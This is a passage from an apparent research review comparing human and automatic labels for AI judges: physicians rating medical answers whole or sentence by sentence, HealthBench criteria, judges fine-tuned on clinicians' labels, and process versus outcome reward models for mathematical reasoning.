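The Llama result shows that prompting gives no advantage unless the model is strong. The three metrics that use references may also have been at a disadvantage because that year's references were machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected (WMT, 2026). But COMETKiwi, a learned metric that needs no reference, did worse than any judge in the table. COMET-22 and xCOMET are also several years old, so the comparison partly reflects the age of the underlying models.

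Tencent's own prompted judge, TransRubric, lists each error with its type and severity before scoring, much as an MQM annotator would. Asking for this detail made little difference with a strong underlying model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. TransRubric scored 0.744 on segments and 0.920 on systems, almost the same as the simpler Gemini entry.

*Hy-MT3* also compares TransRubric, running on two other models, with ten professional annotators who scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. Scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points across the annotators and 3.3 across ten runs of the judge. The judge was therefore more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Accuracy is better tested against a reference score, which translation experts made by revising and averaging the ten annotators' scores. The annotators ranked pairs of translations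 in the same order as the reference 54.7% of the time on average. The judge did so 59.9% of the time, a higher rate than seven of the ten annotators achieved, even though the reference was based on the annotators' scores.

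## Medical answers: physicians, whole answers and single sentences

Professional translators ranked systems in almost the same order whether they scored whole segments or marked each error. Finer labels made more difference with medical answers, but they were not always an improvement.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan et al., 2025) used 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app. Each question had one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers hired six physicians through a freelancing site, and three of them rated each answer on whether it was correct, whether it was relevant to the question, and whether it communicated risks. Each physician rated the same answers both as a whole and one sentence at a time, using six randomly chosen sentences per answer.

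The table shows how much the physicians agreed, measured by kappa. For the last column, the researchers combined each physician's sentence ratings into a single yes or no for the whole answer.

| | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Sentence ratings took 460 seconds per answer on average, compared with 239 for a whole-answer rating. Rating three sentences instead of six would remove most of the extra time, and scores from three had a correlation of more than 0.8 with scores from all six. Part of that correlation comes from overlap, because the three sentences are among the six, and it would be about 0.71 even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated. The spread between physicians is better evidence for using three sentences,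 since it was smaller than for whole answers on correctness and risks, and only slightly larger on relevance.

### Why correctness gained and relevance lost

One patient asked whether the acne drug isotretinoin is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby if she became pregnant. The sentence "It is not an antibiotic" is correct whatever the rest of the answer says, so a physician can judge it alone, much as an MQM annotator judges a mistranslated word. A physician who rates the whole answer must also decide how much one wrong sentence among eight should count, and physicians may disagree about that.

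A sentence's relevance depends on the other sentences in the answer. "It is not an antibiotic" answers half of the question, but the instructions asked whether the text addressed all of the patient's concerns, which hardly any single sentence can do. One physician might accept the sentence as a partial answer while another marks it down as incomplete. Risks are even harder to judge, because the usual fault is a missing warning. If an answer never mentions birth defects, every sentence in it may be correct, and the physician has to think of the warning without a prompt from the text.

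Bologna and colleagues were following up an earlier result about faithfulness, meaning that a summary says only what its source supports. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had three people judge each of 120 summaries of stories and biomedical papers. Some annotators scored whole summaries, while others judged whether each clause was faithful, and the researchers averaged these yes-or-no answers. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 with whole-summary scores to 6.8 with clause judgments for the stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the main set of papers.

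Averaging partly explains this. If each person misjudged a random tenth of the clauses in a 25-clause summary, their scores would typically be off by only about 6 points.

Krishna and colleagues also tested how accurately annotators label clauses. They planted errors in 50 clauses, mixed them with 50 unaltered ones, and found that annotators classified 93% correctly. They did not run the same test on whole-summary ratings, so the result doesn't show which method is more accurate.

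*CQA-Eval* has no such check, and its two rating methods give different results for the physicians' answers. These scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when raters judged them whole, but 0.99 when raters judged single sentences. GPT-4's answers scored 0.92 and 0.98, and Llama's scored 0.93 both ways. Bologna and colleagues suspect that whole-answer raters marked the physicians down for being brief. If so, a judge trained on those ratings would learn to treat short answers as less correct. But raters who see the whole answer can notice that something important is missing, which the sentence ratings would not record.

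The physicians also re-rated six answers at the end of the study. On correctness, they repeated their own verdict 97% of the time when rating whole answers and 86% when rating sentences, whereas different physicians agreed with each other more often on sentences. Six answers are too few to settle anything, but the result is a reason not to assume that when physicians agree more with each other, each is judging more carefully.

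### How the choice of kappa changes the result

Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement as if annotators used every label equally often. With *k* labels:

$$\kappa_{\text{Randolph}} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

The researchers merged the original five-point ratings into three labels, so chance agreement is one third. A kappa of 0.90 then means physicians agreed on about 93% of sentences, and 0.74 means they agreed on about 83% of whole answers.

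Cohen's kappa instead calculates chance agreement from how often annotators gave each label, and the two measures differ greatly when nearly everything is marked correct. Suppose two people each mark a random 97% of sentences correct and the rest incorrect, without reading any of them. They will agree on 94%, which gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.91 and a Cohen's kappa of 0. The physicians did read the sentences, but average correctness in the sentence ratings was 0.93 or higher for all three sources, so some of the rise from 0.74 to 0.90 may have come from there being fewer faults to disagree about.

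The gap also appears in other medical data. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed on 84% of verdicts on average. Cohen's kappa was 0.61, and a version of kappa that ignores how common each label is was 0.68. With two labels, that version equals Randolph's kappa. In *DischargeBench* (2026), physicians gave most conversations a 4 or 5, so they agreed closely on the general level of quality but could not reliably rank the conversations.

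The rule for combining sentence labels also affects the results. *CQA-Eval* counted an answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, but as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and the same applied to risks. Under the first rule, a physician who wrongly rejects 3% of sentences would reject about 17% of correct six-sentence answers. For risks, combining the labels removed most of the apparent benefit of labelling sentences, as agreement fell from 0.43 to 0.27, compared with 0.24 for whole answers.

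Even the direction of a change in kappa can be misleading. Combining the three relevance labels into two lowered kappa from 0.32 to 0.29 but raised raw agreement from about 55% to 65%.

Bologna and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a prompted judge, with both sets of instructions. When it rated single sentences on the three-point scale instead of whole answers, it agreed with the physicians more on correctness and risks but less on relevance. When the researchers combined its sentence ratings into a yes or no, agreement was lower than with whole answers on all three qualities. The physicians' agreement with one another on correctness had improved whether their sentence ratings were kept separate or combined, so the finer instructions helped them more than they helped the model. GPT-4o still agreed with physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with one another. The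 researchers didn't train GPT-4o on the sentence labels, so the test shows little about what a learned judge would gain from them.

### Physicians as authors of the criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of health conversations, uses physicians' knowledge without training the judge on their labels. Physicians write criteria for each conversation and assign each criterion −10 to +10 points. A prompted judge, GPT-4.1, then decides which criteria an answer meets. For the isotretinoin question, one criterion might award points for a warning about birth defects, and another might deduct points for calling the drug an antibiotic.

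With a written criterion, GPT-4.1 only has to find the warning in the text and doesn't need to know that isotretinoin requires one. The criterion also makes a missing warning as easy to check as a false statement, which could help in judging the quality that physicians in *CQA-Eval* agreed on least.

To test the judge, OpenAI later had 186 physicians make 60,896 yes/no decisions about whether answers met 34 widely used criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases. They also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, and physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 answers,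 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.707.

A macro-F1 of about 0.7 is compatible with nearly 80% agreement because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. If two physicians each mark 77% of criteria as met and agree on 78% of cases, both say "met" on 66% and both say "not met" on 12%. F1 is then 0.86 for "met" and 0.52 for "not met", which average 0.69. Cohen's kappa for the same labels would be 0.38.

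Little of the disagreement arises because some physicians are consistently harsher than others. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, lasting differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. Correcting for harsh and lenient annotators, as essay researchers do, would therefore remove little of the disagreement.

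Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but on only 13% of cases where the medical evidence itself was uncertain, the same rate as when nothing was uncertain. Asking clearer questions might therefore improve agreement more than hiring different physicians would, but probably only modestly, because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the remaining variation came from momentary inconsistency.

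Judges usually score higher against a majority vote than against individual physicians. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), GPT-4o-mini matched the majority of three physicians on 96.2% of 79 answers about health records, well above the physicians' agreement with one another.

Written criteria reflect both what their writers know and what they overlook. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench weights its criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a language model inserted errors into answers to HealthBench questions, and three strong graders then scored pairs of answers. Each grader's most common result was a tie, and all three reached the same verdict on only 37.7% of pairs. The ties probably arose because a criterion catches an error only if its writer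 anticipated it. The successor benchmark, HealthBench Professional, has a newer grader, GPT-5.4, but a stronger grader cannot make up for missing criteria.

More detailed criteria can still help a prompted judge. In *RubricsTree* (2026), replacing broad scores with a tree of yes/no criteria raised a judge's kappa with six experts from 0.431 to 0.787. The new criteria probably differed in content as well as detail, so the finer format may not explain all of the gain.

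### Experts, lay people and prompted judges

Without expert criteria, a prompted judge's choices may be closer to those of lay people than to those of experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two model answers to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 and ten lay people for each field compared the same pairs of answers.

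| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

The experts objected to advice that could do harm, such as telling someone what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It also tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, while the experts wanted answers that a patient could understand. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed agreement by four percentage points, or one question in 25.

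Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agrees more with lay people than with experts because its developers trained it on lay people's preferences. If they are right, even a judge that is only prompted inherits annotators' errors from its RLHF training. They did not test this explanation, which would require comparing models trained on expert preferences with models trained on lay preferences.

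Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a larger collection of data. For *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, they assembled 20 labelled datasets, called JUDGE-BENCH, and prompted 11 models to reproduce the labels. For ratings on a scale, every model had a higher average correlation with non-experts than with experts. The researchers speculate that non-experts rely more on surface features that models also pick up. But the experts and non-experts rated different datasets, so the experts' tasks may have been harder. One set of 350 conversations has safety labels from both groups, and GPT-4o agreed about equally poorly with each, with a kappa of −0.20 for the experts and −0.22 for the non-experts.

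On medical safety, six of the models had kappas between −0.03 and 0.01, no better than chance. But models often gave an explanation instead of a verdict on these items, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced missing verdicts with random ones, which pulls kappa towards zero. These kappas therefore partly measure how often models gave no verdict.

### Judges trained on physicians' labels

Most medical LLM judges are prompted rather than fine-tuned. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which 11 fine-tuned the judge on labelled data. Two recent projects trained judges on physicians' labels and compared them with the same models before training. This comparison measures how much the physicians' labels helped, but not whether labels from non-physicians would have helped less.

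In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes/no criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 decisions by physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. They tested it on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 models whose answers were not used in training. Two groups of physicians labelled the test answers, and the table shows each judge's macro-F1 against their labels.

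| Judge | Mostly junior physicians | More senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The trained judge agreed with each group of physicians more than the two groups agreed with each other (average macro-F1 of 0.772), though it may have done so partly by copying errors that both groups share. GPT-5.1 did worse, partly because it was strict. It marked 37% of criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51% and 54%.

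The test was easier than it appears. Physicians had labelled answers from 23 models to the same 250 cases, and the 12 training models and 11 test models add up to 23. The judge had apparently been trained on the same questions and criteria it was tested on, so only the answers were new.

The criteria also require more than physicians normally write. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the questions, the answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. The judge thus learned to apply a demanding checklist, which is different from learning to recognise an answer a good physician would give.

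In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer labels. They trained their judge, PrecepTron, from the open model Qwen3-32B on between 2 and 46 cases per task, with several responses to each case. One task was to score lists of possible diagnoses for difficult *New England Journal of Medicine* cases from 0 to 5. Training raised the share of scores within one point of the physicians' from 82% to 92%, matching the agreement between physicians. On another task, with a 19-point scale, training on 93 scored responses to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%, while physicians reached 67%. Among prompted judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68% but GPT-5 only 30%, so a developer who relied on prompting would have had to choose the right model.

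The physicians' scores were less useful in a prompt. Giving the untrained model five scored examples lowered its agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. Automatically optimising the prompt with the training cases lowered agreement on patient management from 72% to 63%.

Physicians gave mostly high scores, so the team repeated training examples with rarer scores to keep the judge from learning to default to common ones. Without this step, kappa for the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, although accuracy hardly changed.

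Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits the preferences and biases of the physicians who scored its examples. In one case it gave the top score to a list of diagnoses that was only arguably right, which the researchers think may reflect lenient scoring by those physicians. They suggest making use of this by training separate judges on generalists' and specialists' scores and comparing the results. PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. But it was trained on scores from those same studies, so a mistake in the original physicians' standard could reappear in its results.

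## Mathematical reasoning: labels for each step

Physicians agreed more closely on the correctness of single sentences than of whole answers, because a reader can check a factual sentence by itself. A reader can largely do the same with a step in a mathematical solution. Unlike most medical questions, many mathematical problems also have one known answer, so a program can label whole solutions at almost no cost. Developers need people only to label the individual steps, so they can measure how much the extra detail helps.

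### Outcome and process reward models

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a table with a shortened version of a model's solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. In the problem, a boat takes in 2 litres of water for every 10 feet that Julia rows. She rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The task is to find how much water the boat takes in before she lands.

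| Step | Process label | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|
| Julia rows 20/16 = 1.25 feet per second | Correct | |
| The shore is 64 × 1.25 = 80 feet away | Correct | |
| For every 10 feet, the boat takes in 2/10 = 0.2 litres | Incorrect | |
| For 80 feet, it takes in 80 × 0.2 = 1.6 litres | – | |
| Final answer: 16 | – | Correct |

The third step should say "for every foot". The fourth gets the multiplication wrong, and the last line gives the right answer anyway.

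An outcome reward model would learn that this whole solution is correct, because its label usually comes from a program that compares the final answer with the known one. A process reward model would learn from the labels in the middle column. Most projects stop labelling at the first mistake. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ProcessBench* that a later step can follow correctly from a wrong number, which makes it hard to say whether that step is correct.

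Comparing whole solutions requires combining a process model's step scores into one number, usually their product or their minimum. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 have a product of about 0.17 and a minimum of 0.2.

The usual test for both kinds of model is best-of-N. A language model writes N solutions to each problem, the judge picks the one it scores highest, and the result is the share of problems where that solution has the right final answer.

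### What human step labels gained

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Prospective annotators had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions, and 21 of 91 passed. The team later dropped four of the 21 because they disagreed with the others too often. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

Each judge then helped choose among 96 solutions per problem, all generated by the same model. The final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the outcome model and 14.1% with the process model. Among solutions with a right answer, 4.4% had a wrong step with the outcome model and 3.5% with the process model. These gaps are too small to show that step labels help. The process model had also started from the outcome model's parameters, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

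The outcome model also learned much of the standard for judging steps without training on step labels. Its scores after each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

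Those rare cases are also the hardest to label. On training solutions, which came mostly from problems the model tended to get wrong, annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. On solutions with right answers, they agreed 87% of the time on whether every step was correct, but kappa was only 0.34. Part of the drop in kappa comes from lopsided labels, since 87% agreement and a kappa of 0.34 imply that chance agreement was about 80%. Still, an annotator rejected at least one solution that the researchers thought was fine, apparently because it had a blank line before the answer.

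About six months later, OpenAI published a similar comparison with harder problems and far more labels, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI also released the dataset, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards a particular method.

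The data company Scale helped to provide the annotators. To qualify, they labelled 30 questions for which the researchers had already decided which steps were wrong, and had to match at least 75% of those decisions. Each later round of labelling included another 10 to 20 such questions. The researchers used the results to remove annotators whose work had got worse and to write teaching material about common mistakes. Such a test measures knowledge, practice and care together, though the pass mark allowed a fair number of errors.

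Lightman and colleagues mostly chose to label solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current process model, since the model must have missed a mistake in each. In a simulation, this made each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

The resulting process model chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. The outcome model did much worse and only slightly beat a majority vote among the solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model reached 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

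The two models had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a smaller experiment to find out where the gain came from. They trained small judges on identical solutions, with labels that came either from a check of the final answer or from the large process model:

- one label per solution, for whether the final answer was right
- one label per solution, for whether the large model accepted every step
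- a label for each step from the large model, up to the first mistake

Judges trained on labels that accept a solution only if every step passed were better than judges trained on final-answer labels, and judges trained on a separate label for each step were better still. The first improvement comes from more accurate labels, because solutions that reach the correct answer through a faulty step no longer count as correct. The second comes only from the added detail. However, these labels came from a single model. Human step labels would be less consistent, so the gain from detail might be smaller with human annotators.

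Lightman and colleagues also think they can explain the earlier result. In their data, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better only when there were more of them.

### Labels from continuing the solution

Few teams can afford 800,000 human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a language model. To label a step, the model completes the solution from that point eight times, and a program checks each final answer. Under the "hard" rule, the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. Under the "soft" rule, the step's label is the share of completions that do. Researchers call this approach Monte Carlo estimation, a general term for estimating a quantity by random sampling.

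Wang and colleagues' judge, trained on these labels, beat an outcome model at choosing from 256 solutions. Across the three models that wrote the solutions, its lead was 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH and 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K.

But a Monte Carlo label measures how often a particular model succeeds from a step onwards, not whether the step is correct. Suppose the model continues from the wrong third step about the boat, and in one try out of ten it rereads the question and gets 16. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so this wrong step will probably count as correct. A correct first step in an Olympiad problem that the model can finish only one time in ten has the same 57% chance of counting as correct, which leaves a 43% chance that it counts as incorrect.

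Extra continuations give a better estimate of the success rate, but it is still 10% for both steps. With 64 continuations, the hard rule would almost certainly accept both. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports the same problem in real data, where Monte Carlo labels correlate poorly with human labels regardless of how capable the model is or how many continuations it writes.

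Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that their judges got steadily worse as they required more successful continuations to label a step "correct". *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) nevertheless finds that steps with very few successful continuations act much like wrong steps labelled "correct". Presumably a stricter requirement catches more wrong steps but also rejects more correct ones in hard problems.

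### Labels from a language model

The other substitute is a prompted judge that reads the solution and marks each step. It doesn't need to finish the problem, but it makes mistakes and tends to overlook errors. Developers usually check such labels by comparing a sample with human judgement. *PRO-Step* (2026), which concerns search-based question answering, reports that its model agreed with the researchers' own labels on 84% of steps in 50 solutions.

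Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba compared judges trained on each of the three kinds of label. They tested the judges on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution or say that there isn't one. On ProcessBench, F1 is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one.

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school to Olympiad level. Its annotators had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and had passed an exam for the job. Many still hesitated over the harder problems, so Zheng and colleagues gave them worked solutions to consult. Three people labelled each solution, with up to two more if they disagreed, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions for which no three agreed. Among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on 96% of the correct solutions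 to school-level problems but only 48% of the faulty solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

The table's middle columns show the share of faulty solutions in which the judge found the first error, then the share of correct solutions it accepted.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | GSM8K: errors found / correct accepted | Omni-MATH: errors found / correct accepted | Average F1, four sets | Best-of-8 |
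|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 53% / 95% | 30% / 86% | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model | 860,000 | 44% / 99% | 22% / 95% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 62% / 91% | 12% / 54% | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The judge trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even with less than a third as many training examples as the others. Its labels came from PRM800K, which covers only MATH problems, yet it was also the best on both Olympiad-level sets.

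The other two judges seem to have learned the biases in their training labels. The Monte Carlo judge rejected almost half of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, as one would expect if the model that continued solutions to produce its labels often failed on hard problems. The judge trained on a language model's labels accepted nearly every solution and missed most errors. Both faults look systematic, because independent labelling errors would largely have averaged out over 860,000 examples. Monte Carlo labels can also produce a lenient judge. One trained on Math-Shepherd's own labels accepted 95% of correct Omni-MATH solutions and found only 4% of the errors.

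The two automatic methods labelled the same solutions, but the human annotators labelled a different set, which may explain part of the human labels' lead. People also wrote the test labels, and they may share some conventions with the PRM800K annotators about what counts as a mistake.

On best-of-8 the order reverses, but the differences are about a point and all three judges did worse than a majority vote among the eight solutions, which scored 66.2%, so I would not read much into the order. Best-of-N also gives a judge no credit for noticing that a right answer came from bad reasoning, which happens often on hard problems. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of right-answer solutions for GSM8K contain a wrong step, compared with 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. On these solutions, the judge trained on PRM800K found the error 38.2% of the time on average, compared with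 3.8% for the same model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if both put the first error in the same place. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived. A judge trained on them was far better at finding errors than the Monte Carlo judge, and about as good as one trained on the language model's labels for the full set. With a larger filtered set of 1.5 million examples, a judge of the same size reached an F1 of 73.5 and beat the majority vote on best-of-8. So automatic labels can do better than PRM800K if there are enough of them and the two methods make different kinds of errors. When one method mislabels a step, the other will often label it correctly, and the filter removes the solution because the two disagree.

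Soft labels are finer than hard ones, with nine possible values after eight continuations, but they did only about as well before the filtering and clearly worse after it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a label of 0.4 on a correct step only adds noise.

Their best judge, which has 72 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 78.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 87.9 when prompted to act as a judge.

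### Four kinds of judge in fourteen subjects

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether step labels also help in other domains. They trained four kinds of judge under a common protocol: discriminative and generative versions of both an outcome model and a process model. The discriminative judges output only a score. The generative judges write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict, and their score is the average probability of a "yes" over 10 or 16 such checks.

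The mathematics judges were trained on PRM800K. Among the discriminative judges, which output only a score, the process model beat the outcome model overall, as Lightman and colleagues had found. Generative judges did better than discriminative ones, but among them the outcome model was slightly ahead. Human step labels therefore helped only the discriminative judges.

Lee and colleagues ran the wider test on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law, health, history and engineering. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B labelled their steps. The table shows how often each judge's choice among 16 solutions had the right answer. A majority vote reached 57.2%.

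| | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| Generative | 70.0% | 64.3% |

Step labels no longer gave discriminative judges an advantage, and the generative process model was almost six points behind the generative outcome model. The overall pattern held when four other models wrote the solutions and when the judges were built on two other base models. The generative outcome model also did best on a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal questions, it beat the generative process model when one model wrote the solutions and roughly tied with it when another did.

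This result is only partial evidence for coarse labels. To train the generative judges, Lee and colleagues had another model, QwQ-32B, write checks of each solution, and kept the checks whose verdict matched the label. For the outcome model, they told QwQ to verify the solution step by step, so the generative outcome model learned from detailed criticism filtered by an accurate coarse label. The two discriminative models give a cleaner comparison of label detail, and they tied.

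The step labels were also probably much less accurate than the outcome labels. A program can check a multiple-choice answer almost perfectly, while Llama had to judge reasoning about law and medicine. It had instructions to mark a step as bad if it was incorrect, off-topic or hard to verify. And best-of-N scores every judge by the final answer, which is what the outcome models had learned to predict.

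### Flipping the labels on purpose

The subject matter and the source of the step labels changed together, so the main results cannot show which mattered. To test the effect of the labels alone, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the step labels in PRM800K, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of a flip at each step. The discriminative process model was highly sensitive to the flipped labels, while the generative one was more robust.

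The sensitivity is a little surprising, because independent errors mostly just increase the amount of data a judge needs. One likely reason is that training ignores every step after the first one labeled incorrect. If each label in a correct ten-step solution has a 10% chance of flipping, the solution has a 65% chance of containing at least one false "incorrect", and the steps after it are lost. The generative model's filter may have partly protected it. If the filter ran after the flipping, QwQ's checks would seldom have matched a flipped label, so the filter would have removed most of the damaged examples before training.

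Random flips don't imitate a language model's mistakes well, though. Llama probably misses the same kinds of legal error repeatedly, and a judge can learn that pattern. Zhang and colleagues compared label sources within mathematics, and a language model's labels did worse than human ones there too. No large set of human step labels exists yet in law or medicine, so nobody can say whether step labels fail outside mathematics or only bad step labels do.

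Noisy labels also don't explain the generative process model's results very well. Lee and colleagues blame its filter, which kept a check only if it matched every step label. Long solutions rarely passed, so the judge trained mostly on short ones. The judge tended to gain least over a majority vote in subjects where the filter changed the typical length most (a correlation of −0.625). But a looser filter closed about a third of the overall gap in length without improving the judge. Replacing 60% of the step labels with ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't improve it either, so I find this explanation only partly convincing.

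### Why long solutions are harder for process models

Suppose a judge accepts each correct step with 98% probability, independently of the others, and rejects a solution if it rejects any step. A correct solution with 5 steps passes with probability 0.98⁵, or 90%. The probability falls to 67% with 20 steps and 36% with 50.

Lee and colleagues prove a more general result. A process model that multiplies its step scores adds up their logarithms, so its errors add up as well. If δ is the error in the logarithm at one step and *T* is the number of steps:

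$$\ln \hat{f} - \ln f = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(\ln \hat{f} - \ln f)^2\right] \;\ge\; (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

Here *f* is the true probability that the solution is correct and *f̂* is the judge's score. The average variance of the step errors is at least σ². Errors more than *k* steps apart are unrelated, and ρ limits how far errors within *k* steps of each other can cancel out. If σ is 0.1 and nearby errors don't cancel, the typical error in log *f̂* is at least 0.22 for 5 steps and 0.45 for 20.

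For outcome models, the matching theorem gives an error limit that doesn't depend on the solution's length, but this follows almost directly from assuming that the variance of their errors has a fixed limit. An outcome model could well be less accurate on a 50-step argument than on a 5-step one. A larger error in the score also doesn't always change which solution ranks first, and flagging a correct step as wrong does no harm if the solution is wrong anyway.

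The measurements give the theory some support. On MMLU-Pro, both process models became worse than the outcome models as solutions grew longer. Across the 14 subjects, the generative process model's gain over a majority vote tended to be smaller where solutions were longer on average (correlation −0.608). For the discriminative process model, the correlation was close to zero (−0.058).

### Right answers with wrong steps

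Lee and colleagues give a second reason why process models struggle. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right final answer. A process model that stops at the first mistake will reject all of these if it works as intended, and both process models did particularly badly on them. Larger process models did even worse, while larger outcome models did better. The outcome models' performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions, which shows that these models weren't just recognising answers.

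Zheng and colleagues deliberately chose equal numbers of right and wrong final answers, so the 15.3% is not a natural rate. The same 521 solutions are 31% of those with right answers, and most of the 521 come from Olympiad-level problems. Lee and colleagues call them "aha" cases, in which a model corrects its own mistake. Some surely are, but ProcessBench also counts a missing justification as an error, and other solutions reach the right answer by luck, like the one about the boat.

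Whether rejecting such a solution is a mistake depends on what the judge is for. Lee and colleagues score judges on the final answer, so rejecting the boat solution counts against them. ProcessBench's own scoring gives a judge credit for finding the bad step. A tutor would want the solution rejected, but someone who only needs the answer, 16, would not. A model that openly corrects itself is a harder case, because the solution as a whole may be sound, and labels that stop at the first mistake cannot record the correction.

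Lee and colleagues recommend discriminative process models for short solutions with clean step labels, and generative outcome models for long solutions or mixed subjects. The generative outcome model took over 100 times as long per solution as either discriminative model, so they suggest a discriminative outcome model where computing power is limited.

### Newer ways to label steps

Some recent work tries to repair automatic labels. *SCAN* (2025) aims to reduce the noise in Monte Carlo labels and the computation needed to produce them. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* retrains the judge in rounds, using the judge's confidence to correct the initial labels. Like the confidence-based retraining described earlier, this method may not correct mistakes that the judge and the labels share.

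Other methods need fewer labels or none. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a process model on the probabilities that a language model assigns, without human step labels or known answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a method that beat a judge trained on step labels by 9.2% on ProcessBench under the same conditions. The same paper reports that Zhang and colleagues' judge still had the best overall result, and cites this as a sign that step labels remain particularly important for finding errors. That judge's step labels came from machines, so the result supports using detailed labels but not necessarily human ones.

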